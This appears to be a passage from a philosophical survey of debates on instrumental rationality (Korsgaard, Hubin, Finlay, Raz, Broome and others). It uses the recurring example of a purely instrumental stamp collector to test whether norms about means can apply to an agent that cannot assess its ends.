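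### Must a norm be one that its subject can break?

Hubin introduces the idea of an empty norm with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king claims to rule the universe and tolerates no disobedience, so he commands only what will happen anyway. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to order one for about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody ever disobeys him, but he has no authority in these scenes.

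Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that an instrumental principle like this would be worthless, but he doubts that the ability to violate a norm is quite the right test. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the experimenter told participants to give electric shocks to a person who in fact received none. Suppose a participant refuses because he accepts a norm against harming innocent people. The norm guides him even though obeying would have harmed nobody. Or suppose someone at a lecture wrongly thinks the speaker's proof is fallacious but politely keeps quiet. He follows a norm of courtesy that he could not have broken, because there was no fallacy to expose. Hubin thinks the king's fault is that he fits his commands to what he expects his subjects to do, whereas a real norm does not get its content from predictions about people's conduct.

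These cases require only a small change to Korsgaard's test. The participant could have pressed the button believing that it would hurt someone, so his circumstances, rather than his will, prevented the violation. The roller coaster example concerns the will, and Hubin accepts Korsgaard's point once she allows for cases like his.

Douglas Lavin's *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004) raises the more basic question of why an agent should have to be able to go wrong in order to be subject to a principle. Lavin calls this requirement the error constraint. On a weak reading, there must be some possible action that would break the principle. "Do whatever you do" fails this test because no action could break it. On a strong reading, the agent itself must be able to break the principle.

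Kant gives some reason to doubt the strong reading. He thinks a perfectly good will could not fail to follow the moral law. The law would not be an imperative for such a will, because imperatives are for beings like us, who don't always do what they see to be good. But the law would still describe what acting well is. So even if imperatives require the possibility of disobedience, as Kant thinks, some standards of good action may not.

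The choice of reading matters for the collector. If an agent's end is just whatever its conduct shows that it most wants, no action could break the instrumental principle, and the principle fails even the weak test. But suppose we can identify the collector's end in another way, for instance by what it would do across a wide range of circumstances, and that it is built so that it never fails to take a means it knows about. Then sitting still while the last stamp goes to someone else would break the principle, although this collector would never do it. On the weak reading, the principle can be a norm for such an agent. Korsgaard needs the strong reading to deny this, and Kant's remark about imperatives does not establish that reading.

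### Can an end last without a judgment of worth?

Hubin thinks that instrumentalists can easily separate ends from conduct. He blames the doctrine of revealed preference for the idea that they can't. On that doctrine, to prefer one thing to another is just to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it. If economists define utility this way, nobody can fail to maximise her own utility. Amartya Sen made an exception for people who choose inconsistently, but Hubin argues that we can never tell from conduct alone that someone is inconsistent. He imagines Arnold, who visits a spa where entering each room costs a dollar. Arnold pays to enter the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. His payments match those of a person with circular preferences who keeps paying to swap one thing for another until she has what she started with. But Arnold is just enjoying the spa, and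 we have to know what they want to tell the two apart. Hubin points out that instrumentalists don't have to accept the doctrine of revealed preference.

Hubin's main example is Amelia, who keeps saying things that start arguments with her overbearing mother, although she doesn't want conflict. Her remarks work against what she wants, so an instrumentalist can tell her to stop. In a second version of the case, Amelia pursues harmony because she thinks it will lead to a healthier relationship, but only standing up to her mother would achieve this. An instrumentalist can criticise this pursuit too, but Hubin concedes in a note that Amelia is not irrational if she doesn't know that she needs to stand up to her mother. She has then made the same kind of error as the woman with the vinegar, so the second version does not meet Korsgaard's demand for a violation. The original version meets it if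 Amelia knows what her remarks will do.

A lasting disposition or plan could play the same role for the collector. It has saved for months, studied forgeries and booked a seat, and an hour after the auction it writes to the winning bidder with an offer. One persisting aim explains all of this, and the fright explains a single lapse. A disposition can persist even when something stops it from showing. For example, a glass in thick packing is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. The collector could therefore have the end throughout the auction without judging that the set was worth having.

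Korsgaard would ask why the collector should follow the lasting motive instead of the momentary one. A motive does not gain authority just by lasting, and the fear may be just as lasting, since the collector may have feared crowds all its life. An instrumentalist can reply that the fear is not an end, because the collector does not look for means of satisfying it or make plans around it. The fear only interferes with plans the collector has made for another purpose. This difference is enough to show that the collector failed to do what its own end required, but a disposition does not establish that it *ought* to have done so.

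Ordinary people also pursue ends that they don't think worth pursuing. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that rational agents have a distinctive capacity for choice, which the usual model of beliefs and desires leaves out. But he questions her idea that choosing an end is already a commitment to its value, and his alternative allows for what he calls cleverness. A man might think that his affair is wrong and will make everyone unhappy, yet plan it with great care. If he knows he has to book the hotel by six and doesn't, while still intending to go, he has failed at something, even though he never thought the affair worth pursuing. Korsgaard can say that some part of him did think so, but then "worth pursuing" means little more than "chosen", and the collector can choose in that sense too.

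### A norm with nothing beneath it

Instrumentalists still have to explain why anyone ought to take the means to an end that no reason supports. Hubin thinks this is Korsgaard's main worry, and that it has little to do with whether people can violate the instrumental principle. Suppose that practical reason supports actions only as means to ends, that an end gives a reason for the means only if there is a reason for the end, and that there are no reasons for final ends in themselves. Then practical reason supports nothing. Hubin rejects the second assumption.

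His model is the philosophy of law. A court order may be valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute may be valid because the legislature passed it in the way the constitution lays down. The chain has to stop at some basic rule. Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers must presuppose that this rule is valid too. H. L. A. Hart answered that it is neither valid nor invalid. It sets the test of validity within a legal system, and it does so because people accept it. Hart compared it with the metre bar in Paris, which was the standard of correctness for measurements in metres, so it makes no sense to say that we assume the bar is correct but cannot prove it.

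Hubin treats final ends in the same way. An agent's valuing something for its own sake is a brute fact about its psychology. For an action to be rationally advisable, in Hubin's sense, is just for it to be suitably related to such facts. So bidding is advisable for the collector, but completing the set is neither advisable nor inadvisable in itself. Korsgaard says that the instrumentalist needs a further principle, that people ought to do what they really want. Hubin replies that this principle only repeats the instrumentalist's own theory.

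Hubin accepts a drawback of his defence, which is that calling an action advisable in this sense doesn't amount to recommending it. He says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons that their values give them. A person can also know that the law requires something and rightly think that this doesn't matter to her decision. Hubin thinks that rational advisability is closer to the agent than law is, because it rests on what she values. This answers the complaint that the standard is arbitrary or comes from outside, but it gives nothing further to consider to the frightened collector, who already knew that a bid would complete the set. Hubin explains how an action can be right or wrong by the agent's own standard, but he doesn't supply the kind of authority that Korsgaard wants to explain.

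James Dreier's *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997) gives a reason for treating the norm about means differently from other norms. An agent might want the set and know that it has to bid, yet never move from wanting an end to taking the means. Giving it a further desire, to take the means to its ends, would not help. Bidding would then be a way of satisfying this desire too, but the agent does not take the means to what it desires, so the new desire would have no more effect than the old one, and nor would a third. The problem resembles the one in Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise, who accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion, and who accepts each rule of inference only as one more premise.

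Dreier concludes that the norm about means cannot get its authority from a desire, because an agent that did not follow the norm could not act on any reason its desires gave it. Moral norms do not seem to have this status, since an agent that ignores them can still have reasons to catch a train or buy a stamp. This gives the instrumentalist a principled answer to Hampton, because someone can accept that the norm about means does not depend on desire without accepting other norms of that kind. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* similarly holds that instrumental norms would exist even if there were no others. Dreier's regress shows most clearly that an agent needs a working ability to get from ends to means. The collector has this ability, even if it sometimes lapses.

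Some Kantians also doubt that norms about means and norms about ends have a common basis. For Korsgaard, both get their authority from the agent's autonomy, her power to give herself laws. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Kant's own division would then make no sense. In that division, the principle about means follows from analyzing the concept of willing an end, but the moral law does not follow from any such analysis. If the division holds, someone could accept everything Kant says about means without conceding anything about which ends to adopt.

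### Is there an instrumental norm at all?

Finlay accepts that instrumentalists have no right to an instrumental norm of reason, and concludes that there isn't one. He holds that any such norm must be possible to violate and so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He starts with the simple rule that people ought to take the means to what they desire, and revises it until it meets the reasonableness requirement.

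The simple rule demands too much, because an end may have several means, and some of them may be unknown to the agent or beyond its powers. The norm should therefore cover only an action that the agent believes is necessary and within its power. It must also leave the agent free to give up the end. Otherwise, the norm would require a man to steal a sapphire ring if he had decided to give his wife one and could get it only by theft. The norm also cannot apply to mere desires. Someone might value world peace and believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. She need not take part in the slaughter or stop valuing peace.

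Finlay therefore replaces desire with intention. In his final version, an agent that intends an end and believes a certain action is the necessary means ought to intend the action or stop intending the end. He thinks this requirement is clearly reasonable and that nobody can violate it.

Finlay first claims that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and therefore to intend whatever means are necessary. It does not follow immediately that the agent intends the particular action he believes is necessary. Suppose a man turns on the light to see the kitten on the floor and avoid stepping on it. He knows that the light will also startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them. Finlay replies that the man expects to see the kitten by turning on the light, and startling the fish plays no part in this. An intention keeps a person's deliberation on a target as circumstances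 change. While the man is trying to see the kitten and believes that he can do so only by turning on the light, his deliberation must also aim at turning it on. Finlay concludes that the man intends to turn on the light.

The usual examples of irrationality then need another description. A smoker who has resolved to quit but lights a cigarette may think he can still quit tomorrow, so he does not believe he must abstain now. If he had resolved never to smoke again from that moment, Finlay says, he abandons that resolution when he lights up and may form a weaker one. Similarly, the woman who turns away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it at that moment.

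The auction is a harder case for Finlay. The collector knew that this was the last copy and that it had to bid at once, and an hour later it was again trying to get the stamp. Finlay has to say that its intention disappeared when the auctioneer called for bids and came back after the sale. He suggests that when a person is not thinking about an intention, the lapse may be a failure of memory, or the person may not really have the intention at that moment. But the collector had forgotten nothing. It is simpler to say that the intention remained and that fright kept the collector from acting on it.

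Finlay's argument rules out this description because he treats an intention to act now as already an active effort to do so. His opponents will say that a person can intend to act now and fail even to try. Joseph Raz suggests that conflict, guilt or remorse can show that someone still had the end. Finlay answers that people can feel these things about ends they only wished for. He is right about the feelings, but continuous planning before and after the lapse is better evidence of an intention than remorse is.

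If Finlay is right, the collector is in the same position as everyone else. In one sense it still ought to bid, because he thinks that every "ought" is relative to some end, and bidding serves the desire for the set. But it would not be rationally required to bid. Korsgaard argues that because there is an instrumental norm, there must also be norms for ends. Finlay agrees that the two go together but concludes that there are no rational norms of either kind.

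### If the moral law constitutes action, how can anyone act badly?

The requirement that norms be violable also creates a problem for Korsgaard's own theory. In the 1999 lecture, Korsgaard says that being guided by the principles of practical reason is constitutive of willing, just as being guided by the rules of English grammar is constitutive of speaking English. She also says that a person is not willing an end unless she determines herself to use the means. Taken strictly, this implies that the woman who walks away from the roller coaster does not will to ride it, so she has not violated the instrumental principle. Nobody could violate it, which is the result Korsgaard found unacceptable in Hume.

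The problem is more serious for morality. Korsgaard holds that an agent is the author of her own action only if she follows the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. In one formulation, it requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, examines the consequence. If following this principle is part of what it is to act, a murder that breaks it seems not to be the murderer's action, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame him for it.

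Korsgaard answers that bad action is defective action. People can be more or less successful at making themselves unified agents, which she calls self-constitution. A bad action is still an action, just as a shabby house is still a house, but it unifies the agent poorly. Pauer-Studer objects that wicked people are often well organised. A poisoner who patiently studies his victim's habits for months may be more unified than many decent people. To show that he is defective as an agent, and not just as a human being, Korsgaard would have to find some disunity in him other than his wickedness.

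Korsgaard also suggests that a bad agent may govern himself by the wrong law. She takes the idea from Plato's *Republic*, which compares badly governed souls to badly governed cities. A person might live by a principle of honour or prudence, or give himself over to wantonness or a single obsession. Pauer-Studer replies that this undermines Korsgaard's case for morality. That case depends on the claims that a free will must follow a law of its own and that this law is the categorical imperative. If a free will can follow the law of honour instead, freedom does not commit anyone to morality.

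Pauer-Studer's solution uses the distinction between constitutive rules, which make a practice what it is, and regulative rules, which guide the people who take part in it. A rule can do both. A chess player who moves a pawn illegally once has made an error, which her opponent corrects. If she keeps doing it, she is no longer playing chess. Similarly, a man who tells a lie violates the categorical imperative as a regulative rule, but he remains a moral agent. Someone who rejects the principle altogether puts his identity as a *moral* agent at risk. Pauer-Studer bases this account on Kant's idea of a realm of ends, a community of rational beings whose laws and purposes could fit together. She argues that the categorical imperative constitutes the practice of morality rather than agency as such. In that practice, people make claims on one another and judge whether those claims are justified.

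This explains how a person can do wrong knowingly and efficiently, but it gives up the attempt to derive morality from agency. The stamp collector does not belong to the practice Pauer-Studer describes, and nothing in her account shows that it must join to be an agent. Korsgaard can keep the more ambitious view if she treats agency as a matter of degree, so that a person who violates a constitutive principle acts badly instead of failing to act. She would then have to say that an agent can defectively will an end while neglecting the means or adopting the end without good reason. That would let the poisoner count as an agent. It would also let the stamp collector count as one, unless she can show that being completely unable to assess one's ends differs in kind from assessing them badly.

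## 1997 to 2020: does an end held for no reason require anything of its holder?

The stamp collector is attracted to stamps but has no reason to want a complete set. If it still ought to bid for the last one, then having an end can affect what an agent ought to do even when the agent has no reason to have that end. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes two ordinary thoughts that seem to conflict. A man can't give himself a reason to buy poison just by making it his goal to kill someone. But if he has that goal and does nothing to achieve it, he seems to fail in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a good end.

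### Bootstrapping

If having an end always gave an agent a reason to take the means, anyone could create a reason to do almost anything by deciding to do it. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* gives the example of a glass of petrol that someone has no reason to drink. Forming the intention to fill his stomach with whatever liquid is to hand would give him a reason to drink it. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, and Michael Bratman first raised it in 1981.

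White gives a milder case in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*. He imagines deciding to turn the square tiles on his bathroom floor by ninety degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working as before. He would have to tear the tiles up, turn them and stick them down again. If his decision gave him a reason to take each step, it would give him a reason to carry out the pointless project, because the project consists of those steps.

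One could reply that the decision creates a reason, but one too weak to notice beside the obvious objections to the project. White therefore adds an argument that doesn't rely on our reactions to the tiles. When people choose between ends, they consider what they would have to do to achieve each one. If intending an end strengthened the case for the means, it would also strengthen the case for the end, since the drawbacks of the means were part of the case against the end. A person would then have to know which end she would choose before she could tell which one she had better reason to choose. Her intention should be the result of her deliberation and cannot also be one of the considerations she weighs.

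The collector never compares its final end with another, so bootstrapping cannot distort its deliberation about final ends. But it does choose among lesser ends, such as attending an auction in Lisbon or one in Vienna on the same day. If choosing Lisbon gave it an extra reason to go there, a bad choice would become better merely because the collector had made it.

### The narrow form and the wide form

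Broome (2002), in *Practical Reasoning*, denies that an intention gives anyone a reason to take the means. In his view an intended end and the means its holder believes necessary are connected by a strict requirement, which is not a reason. The solution depends on how one states the instrumental principle, where E is an end and M a means:

- **Narrow form:** If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M.
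- **Wide form:** Rationality requires you to make it the case that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

In the narrow form, "requires" applies only to intending M, so if you intend E and hold the belief, rationality requires you to intend M. In the wide form, "requires" applies to the whole conditional, so even if you intend E and hold the belief, it does not follow that rationality requires you to intend M.

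Broome draws a parallel with belief. Suppose that whenever you believe a proposition, you ought to believe whatever it entails. Since every proposition entails itself, it would follow that you ought to believe whatever you already believe, however foolish. More plausibly, you ought not to believe a proposition while refusing to believe what it entails. You may be able to resolve the conflict only by giving up the original belief.

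A man who intends to poison his neighbour and knows that he must buy the poison can likewise satisfy the wide form by intending to buy it or by giving up the murder. The wide form does not favour either. (He would also satisfy it if he stopped believing that he needed the poison, but that belief should depend on the evidence.) The narrow form requires him to intend to buy the poison for as long as he intends the murder.

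### Which form applies to the collector?

The collector can comply with the wide form in either way whenever the end is not its final one. Suppose it intends to go to Lisbon and then learns that it can pay for the ticket only by selling half the album. It drops the trip because going would set the collection back. Most of an agent's planning concerns ends like this, and here the collector lacks nothing a human planner has.

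The difference appears when the end is the set itself. Suppose again that the owner of the last stamp won't give it up while alive, and that the collector faces no risk of being caught. A human collector can give up the set because it isn't worth a life, but the purely instrumental collector can't. The narrow form requires the instrumental collector to intend to kill the owner. The wide form requires it only to intend the killing or stop intending to complete the set, but the collector can't reach the second option by reasoning.

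A borrower who must either return a library book or pay for it has to pay once she has lost the book. Similarly, if the collector's end could not change, the collector would have only one way to comply with the wide form, and in practice the two forms would require the same thing. Bootstrapping would then seem to return for any agent whose end cannot change.

But a purely instrumental agent's ends can change without a reason, as when a fever rids the collector of its interest in stamps. One could design a creature that dropped an end whenever it noticed that it did not intend the necessary means. That creature would always satisfy the wide form without judging any of its ends. An agent can therefore comply without assessing its ends, though it has to assess them to choose well between dropping an end and intending the means.

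The wide form therefore applies to the collector, which usually complies by taking the means. This form implies only that the collector would be incoherent if it planned to get the stamp but refused to plan the killing, not that it *ought* to kill the owner. The narrow form implies, less plausibly, that rationality requires the killing itself. Someone who thinks that neither form applies needs a further argument, such as Korsgaard's claim that an agent of this kind cannot violate the principle, or Finlay's claim that nobody can.

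### Raz on what goes wrong

Raz thinks that the wide form fails to prevent bootstrapping. Suppose you have a reason to make it true that, if you intend E, you do M. You could conform to this reason either by doing M or by abandoning E. Raz holds that you have a reason to do anything that is a way of conforming to a reason you have. So while you intend E, you have a reason to do M. He agrees that it may not be true that you *ought* to do M, since there may be more to say for abandoning E. But Broome and Wallace, who both adopt the wide form, wanted to rule out even a weak reason for the murderer to buy poison.

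Raz's step from the conditional reason to a reason for M needs a restriction. Without one, a reason to phone your mother would also be a reason to phone her or set fire to the kitchen, and you could conform to that reason by setting fire to the kitchen. Raz blocks this by denying that a reason to do one thing is always a reason to do that thing or another. With the restriction, his argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the wide form states a reason or an ought. Broome can avoid the problem by holding that a requirement of rationality is neither, but he then has to explain what is wrong with violating one.

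Wallace argues that someone who intends an end must believe that she can achieve it. If she also believes that she can achieve it only if she intends the means, and knows that she doesn't intend them, her beliefs contradict one another, and Wallace thinks this contradiction is what makes her irrational. Raz replies that a false belief about what one can achieve usually does harm by making a person waste effort on the impossible. The person who neglects the means isn't making the effort, so her false belief is fairly harmless. He adds that people have no general reason to remove contradictions from their beliefs. We all know that some of our beliefs are false, and learning that three of them conflict doesn't show us which one to give up.

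Raz's own explanation concerns how the agent's mind works. He describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but has no intention of ever making one. Whether or not she should buy the car, her capacity to form intentions and carry them out has malfunctioned. The result may be no worse than if it had worked. A would-be murderer who dithers until his intended victim leaves the country has the same defect, and it saves the victim's life. Raz counts this defect as irrationality because it involves the capacities that people use to recognise and respond to reasons. Dropping things or confusing left and right also stops people from achieving their ends, but it isn't irrational.

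Raz treats reasons for taking means as a separate matter, and thinks people can have them without having the relevant end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food. Raz calls the general rule the facilitative principle: if there is undefeated reason to do something, there is reason to follow one of the available plans that would make it possible, whatever the agent wants.

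Raz uses stamp collecting to show that goals still make some difference. Buying a collectable stamp probably has no point for someone who doesn't collect, but a collector has a reason to buy one. Raz says that the goal activates a reason that was already there, conditional on having the goal, but only if the goal is worthwhile. The purely instrumental collector also has a reason to bid if collecting stamps is worthwhile, though it can't recognise what makes this a reason, and it has no such reason if collecting is worthless. In either case, it malfunctions if it sits at the auction and does nothing.

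### Is instrumental rationality a myth?

From this Raz draws the conclusion in his title, that there is no distinct kind of rationality concerned with means. If there were, there should be mistakes peculiar to it, and he finds none. A teacher may believe that he ought to care how well he teaches but fail to care, through weakness of will. Or he may care, and know that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but fail to write them, again through weakness of will. Only the second failure concerns means to an end he has, but Raz thinks the teacher falls short of the same standard in both cases. Similarly, chronic indecision can keep people from adopting ends as well as from pursuing them.

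Even if people use the same capacities to reason about ends and means, it doesn't follow that any agent able to reason about means can also reason about ends. Cooking and chess both rely on memory, so a poor memory can harm both, but some good cooks can't play chess.

Raz accepts that many animals have ends and can't adopt them for reasons. These animals consider alternatives and try again when they fail. They nearly fit the definition of a purely instrumental agent, although Raz adds that animals with little grasp of the distant future can have only fairly simple ends. He thinks the human ability to reason about ends changes how the simpler abilities work, rather than simply adding to them, so that people deliberate even about eating and finding shelter, and may refuse to do what their bodies urge. If he is right, the collector is a poor model of how people reason about means. But his view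 leaves room for a creature that plans years ahead and still can't assess its ends.

Sobel's *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005) accepts much of Raz's argument but rejects its conclusion. Sobel agrees that what an agent has reason to do is a separate question from whether it functions well, and compares this to the distinction between a belief's truth and the evidence for it. But he doubts that Raz's examples are free of instrumental failures. Someone who can't settle on an end may also have the end of not wasting time, or of living by her own advice, which her dithering frustrates.

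Sobel thinks that even if the examples work, they call for a less drastic change. We could let instrumental rationality cover both neglecting the means to one's ends and failing to adopt the ends one recommends to oneself. He calls this "broad" instrumental rationality. In both cases the agent fails to follow her own view of what to do, which differs from having a mistaken view of what is valuable. Sobel compares failing to follow one's own view to an invalid argument, and having a mistaken view of what is valuable to an argument with a false premise. People who disagree about an argument's premises can often agree about whether it is valid. Similarly, they can agree about what a given end calls for while disagreeing about whether anyone should pursue it.

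On this account the collector has a good claim to be reasoning correctly. If it works out that it must bid and then bids, its reasoning is like a valid argument from a premise it has never examined. A person who sees that a valid argument leads to an absurd conclusion can reject a premise, but the collector can't treat the wickedness of a plan as a reason to reject the end that led to it. Its broad instrumental rationality adds little to the familiar narrow kind, because it never recommends final ends to itself.

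Another of Sobel's examples causes trouble for Raz. You think it would be crazy to go to a party, but you decide to go anyway. You should bring beer, and you forget. This looks like a practical mistake, even though you weren't pursuing anything you took to be valuable. Raz allows that people can have ends against their better judgment, and he can call the lapse a malfunction. But he understands rationality in general as responding to apparent reasons, and it is harder for him to explain the lapse as a failure to do that. Sobel suggests that adopting an end might amount to treating it *as if* it were valuable. The collector could do that just by pursuing its stamps, so the suggestion would remove the difficulty only by leaving very little content in the idea of value.

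*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* later defended a conclusion close to Raz's, that philosophers can do without instrumental rationality. But it keeps a structural part of practical rationality, which concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, and denies that this part reduces to apparent reasons, rules for belief or the categorical imperative. The collector's plans could still meet or violate such structural standards, even if philosophers stopped calling them "instrumental rationality".

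### Reasons that come from the worth of the end

White says that reasons for taking means come from whatever makes the end worth pursuing. On the simplest version of this idea, we have reason to take every necessary means to a worthwhile end. Suppose White only has time either to spend the afternoon with his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or to see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are worthwhile, so this version oddly implies that he still has a reason to cross the river after deciding on the exhibition, when crossing would be a pointless detour.

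John Brunero and Niko Kolodny have suggested that intentions matter here because they help predict what a person will do. For Kolodny, a reason to achieve an end gives a reason to take a step only to the extent that the step is likely to help bring the end about. If White intends to see the paintings, he probably won't go on to visit Gilly, so he has little or no reason to cross the river. White objects that this brings back a mild form of bootstrapping. Suppose a person has better reason to achieve Y than X, each end requires three steps, and she chooses X. Her choice makes her likely to complete the steps to X and unlikely to complete the steps to Y. She may then have more reason to take the first step to X than the first step to Y, merely because she chose X.

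White's solution is to include the purpose in what the agent has reason to do. If an agent has a reason to do E, and M is necessary for E, then the agent has a reason to do M in order to do E. White has a reason to walk north in order to see Gilly, but none to walk north in order to reach an exhibition in the south. He discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a doctor as an objection. Only a lethal dose of a drug will relieve a dying patient's pain, and he wants it. If the doctor gives it to him out of revenge, then on White's view she has not done what she had reason to do, which was to give the drug in order to relieve him.

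The collector bids in order to complete the set. If the set has some worth, this is what the collector has reason to do, and it acts with the right purpose, though not because the set has worth. If the set has no worth, the collector has no reason to do anything it does for the sake of the set, however well it plans. White treats coherence as a separate question. In his example, Carla is determined to ruin Ralph's reputation but keeps passing up chances to do so. She is irrational, but she has no reason to spread rumours about him. The collector can be as coherent as anyone while having no reason for anything it does, and it cannot find out whether it is in that situation.

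### A standard inside intentional action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality mentions the suggestion that being instrumentally rational, or tending to be, is part of what it is to intend, desire or act. Markos Valaris develops a similar idea to explain how the requirement to take the means to one's ends can apply to people with bad ends. If there is decisive reason not to pursue an end, the balance of reasons presumably counts against the means too. Valaris concludes that the requirement is a standard internal to intentional action and doesn't depend on our having reasons to comply with it. On this view, meeting the requirement is part of exercising one's agency well.

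A man who fills a bath with the plug out, knowing that the water is running away, is filling it badly, whether or not anyone needs a bath. The collector likewise acts badly, as an agent, if it tries to complete the set and knowingly lets the last stamp go to someone else. No view considered so far is more favourable to the collector. The standard applies to it in full because it acts intentionally, and it can meet the standard without any opinion about the worth of stamps.

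This is a constitutive standard of the kind constitutivists look for, but it doesn't help them with morality, because a poisoner can meet it by being careful. Like the standards for knives, it also gives no one a reason to meet it by itself, and a person with a terrible end may have excellent reason to be a bad agent.

### One source or two in Kant

Kant's readers have a parallel dispute about whether hypothetical imperatives have any authority of their own. Korsgaard traces both hypothetical imperatives and the moral law to the agent's autonomy. She thinks that a person who wills an end has to treat her own act of will as a law for her, and that in this sense her willing makes the end good. The collector doesn't give itself laws in this way. If Korsgaard is right, it isn't following a hypothetical imperative when it bids, even if it makes the bid that the imperative would prescribe.

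Camillia Kong's *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* (2012) gives hypothetical imperatives and the moral law separate sources. Kant says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that theoretical reason judges whether a person has the power to bring about what she wants. Kong therefore takes a hypothetical imperative to be causal knowledge that a person uses to get what she desires. People learn from experience what pleases them and what produces it, and form rules about how to get it. These rules are recommendations for someone who has a certain purpose. Kant observes that she can always escape them by giving up the purpose, but that she cannot escape the moral law this way.

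Kong discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has resolved to kill someone. On Korsgaard's account, reasoning about means already commits him to principles he could will as universal law, so he has to abandon the killing. Kong thinks this makes moral and prudential reasoning too much alike, because morality can restrain the pursuit of self-interest only if its authority has a different source from that of prudence. On Kong's view, the Mafioso may reason correctly about how to kill and still be wrong to do it.

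The collector can reason correctly too, because it can learn about causes and apply what it learns. Kong supports her reading with Kant's footnote about the calculating being that has no inkling of the moral law. But Kant's way of escaping a hypothetical imperative resembles the second way of satisfying Broome's wide form, and the collector cannot use it when the objection is to the set itself. "Bid if you want the set" is still a hypothetical imperative, because it would no longer apply if a fever ended the collector's interest in stamps. The moral law would still apply to a person who had lost all interest in being good.

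Jamsheed Siyar argued in the *Kantian Review* in 2013 that hypothetical imperatives are conditional on permissible ends. On this reading, a hypothetical imperative applies to the collector at an honest auction, but not when it plans with equal skill to poison the owner. This explains why a murderer gains no reason to buy poison. It is less clear where a murderer goes wrong if he still means to kill but forgets to buy the poison. He hasn't violated a hypothetical imperative, because none applied to him, so we would need a separate standard of coherence, such as the wide form, to explain his mistake.

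## 1999 to 2019: does being one agent require governing one's own ends?

When the collector bids for a stamp, a desire for stamps moves it, but the bid is the collector's own act. Korsgaard thinks that explaining this difference between an agent and its desires leads from agency to morality. On her view, a person must choose the principles she acts on to be one agent at all. The collector does not choose its final end, so it seems that its bids could not be its own.

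Korsgaard contrasts two models of the soul in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999). On the Combat Model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion struggle for control, and the person does whatever the winner moves her to do. On the Constitutional Model, which she attributes to Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs, like the offices of a state. Passion proposes an action, reason accepts or rejects it, and the whole person does the resulting action. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett (2011) illustrates the comparison with a demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. A Canadian pundit who makes the demand speaks only for himself, but if the foreign minister makes it, Canada has made it, because the country's constitution authorises the minister to speak for the whole.

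### Why one occasion is not enough

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard builds a theory of action on this comparison. To act, she says, is to make yourself the cause of an end. You must be a *cause*, so you have to take means that work, as the hypothetical imperative requires. The cause must also be *you*, not just a force inside you, and she thinks this requires the categorical imperative. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

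1. An action belongs to the agent as a whole and not to one of her desires.
2. So when her desires conflict, something that counts as her own must settle which one she acts on.
3. Only a principle of choice with which she identifies can do this.
4. If the principle held for this one occasion only, nothing would distinguish her from the desire she acted on.
5. So she must will a principle that also covers other, relevantly similar occasions.

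Suppose a man has promised to send his mother a letter by tonight's post, but he also wants to go to bed. If he writes only because his desire to write happens to be stronger, he merely watches one desire win out over the other. If he writes because he thinks people should send promised letters on time, he can regard the choice as his own doing. Korsgaard calls such principles "provisionally universal" because he may meet an exception he had not thought of, such as a fire next door. He must then revise the principle, not merely ignore it.

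Korsgaard uses the term "particularistic willing" for willing that holds for one occasion only. A man who willed like this might try to distinguish himself from his desires by saying of each in turn, "I am the one who acts on that." Korsgaard answers that "that" can only mean the desire he is acting on now, so his statement is empty. As Pauer-Studer explains, Korsgaard compares him with someone who rejects the basic rules of logic and so would have a jumble of unconnected beliefs rather than a working mind.

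Garnett doubts that only a principle can do this. A person can also identify with a higher-order desire, such as a desire to be moved by his affection for his mother. Korsgaard could reply that he might step back from this desire and see it as one more force inside him. But he might step back from a principle in the same way, and then he would need a further principle to choose by. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act, and they act on an attitude they have not yet questioned.

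The attitude also does not have to be general. Garnett takes from Frankfurt the case of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot sign the papers, although she has not changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to keep this child and wants this desire to move her, but she need not have a view about other mothers or any later child of her own. It is hard to deny that she acts. She can still recognise her desire as one of a familiar type, just as a child who would refuse an identical copy of his blanket still knows that his own is a blanket.

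The collector acts on something more general than the mother does. It bids today for the same purpose as last month, and would do so at any auction where it could afford the stamp. But it cannot step back and ask whether to keep this pattern. Korsgaard's argument gives some support to the claim that an agent who does step back needs something to choose by, but it does not show that an agent who never does so is only a heap of impulses.

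### From a universal principle to the moral law

Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative from the moral law because a principle can be universal without being moral. The categorical imperative tells an agent to act only on principles she can will as universal laws, while the moral law tells her to act only on principles that all rational beings could follow together in a workable system. In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics*, Kahn cites passages where Korsgaard acknowledges the gap between the two. She wrote in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that the law of a free will might range over the desire of the moment, which would make the agent a wanton, or over the agent's whole life, which would make her some sort of egoist, and that it is the moral law only if it ranges over every rational being. In the 2009 book, she admits that her argument against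 particularistic willing does not obviously lead to the moral law.

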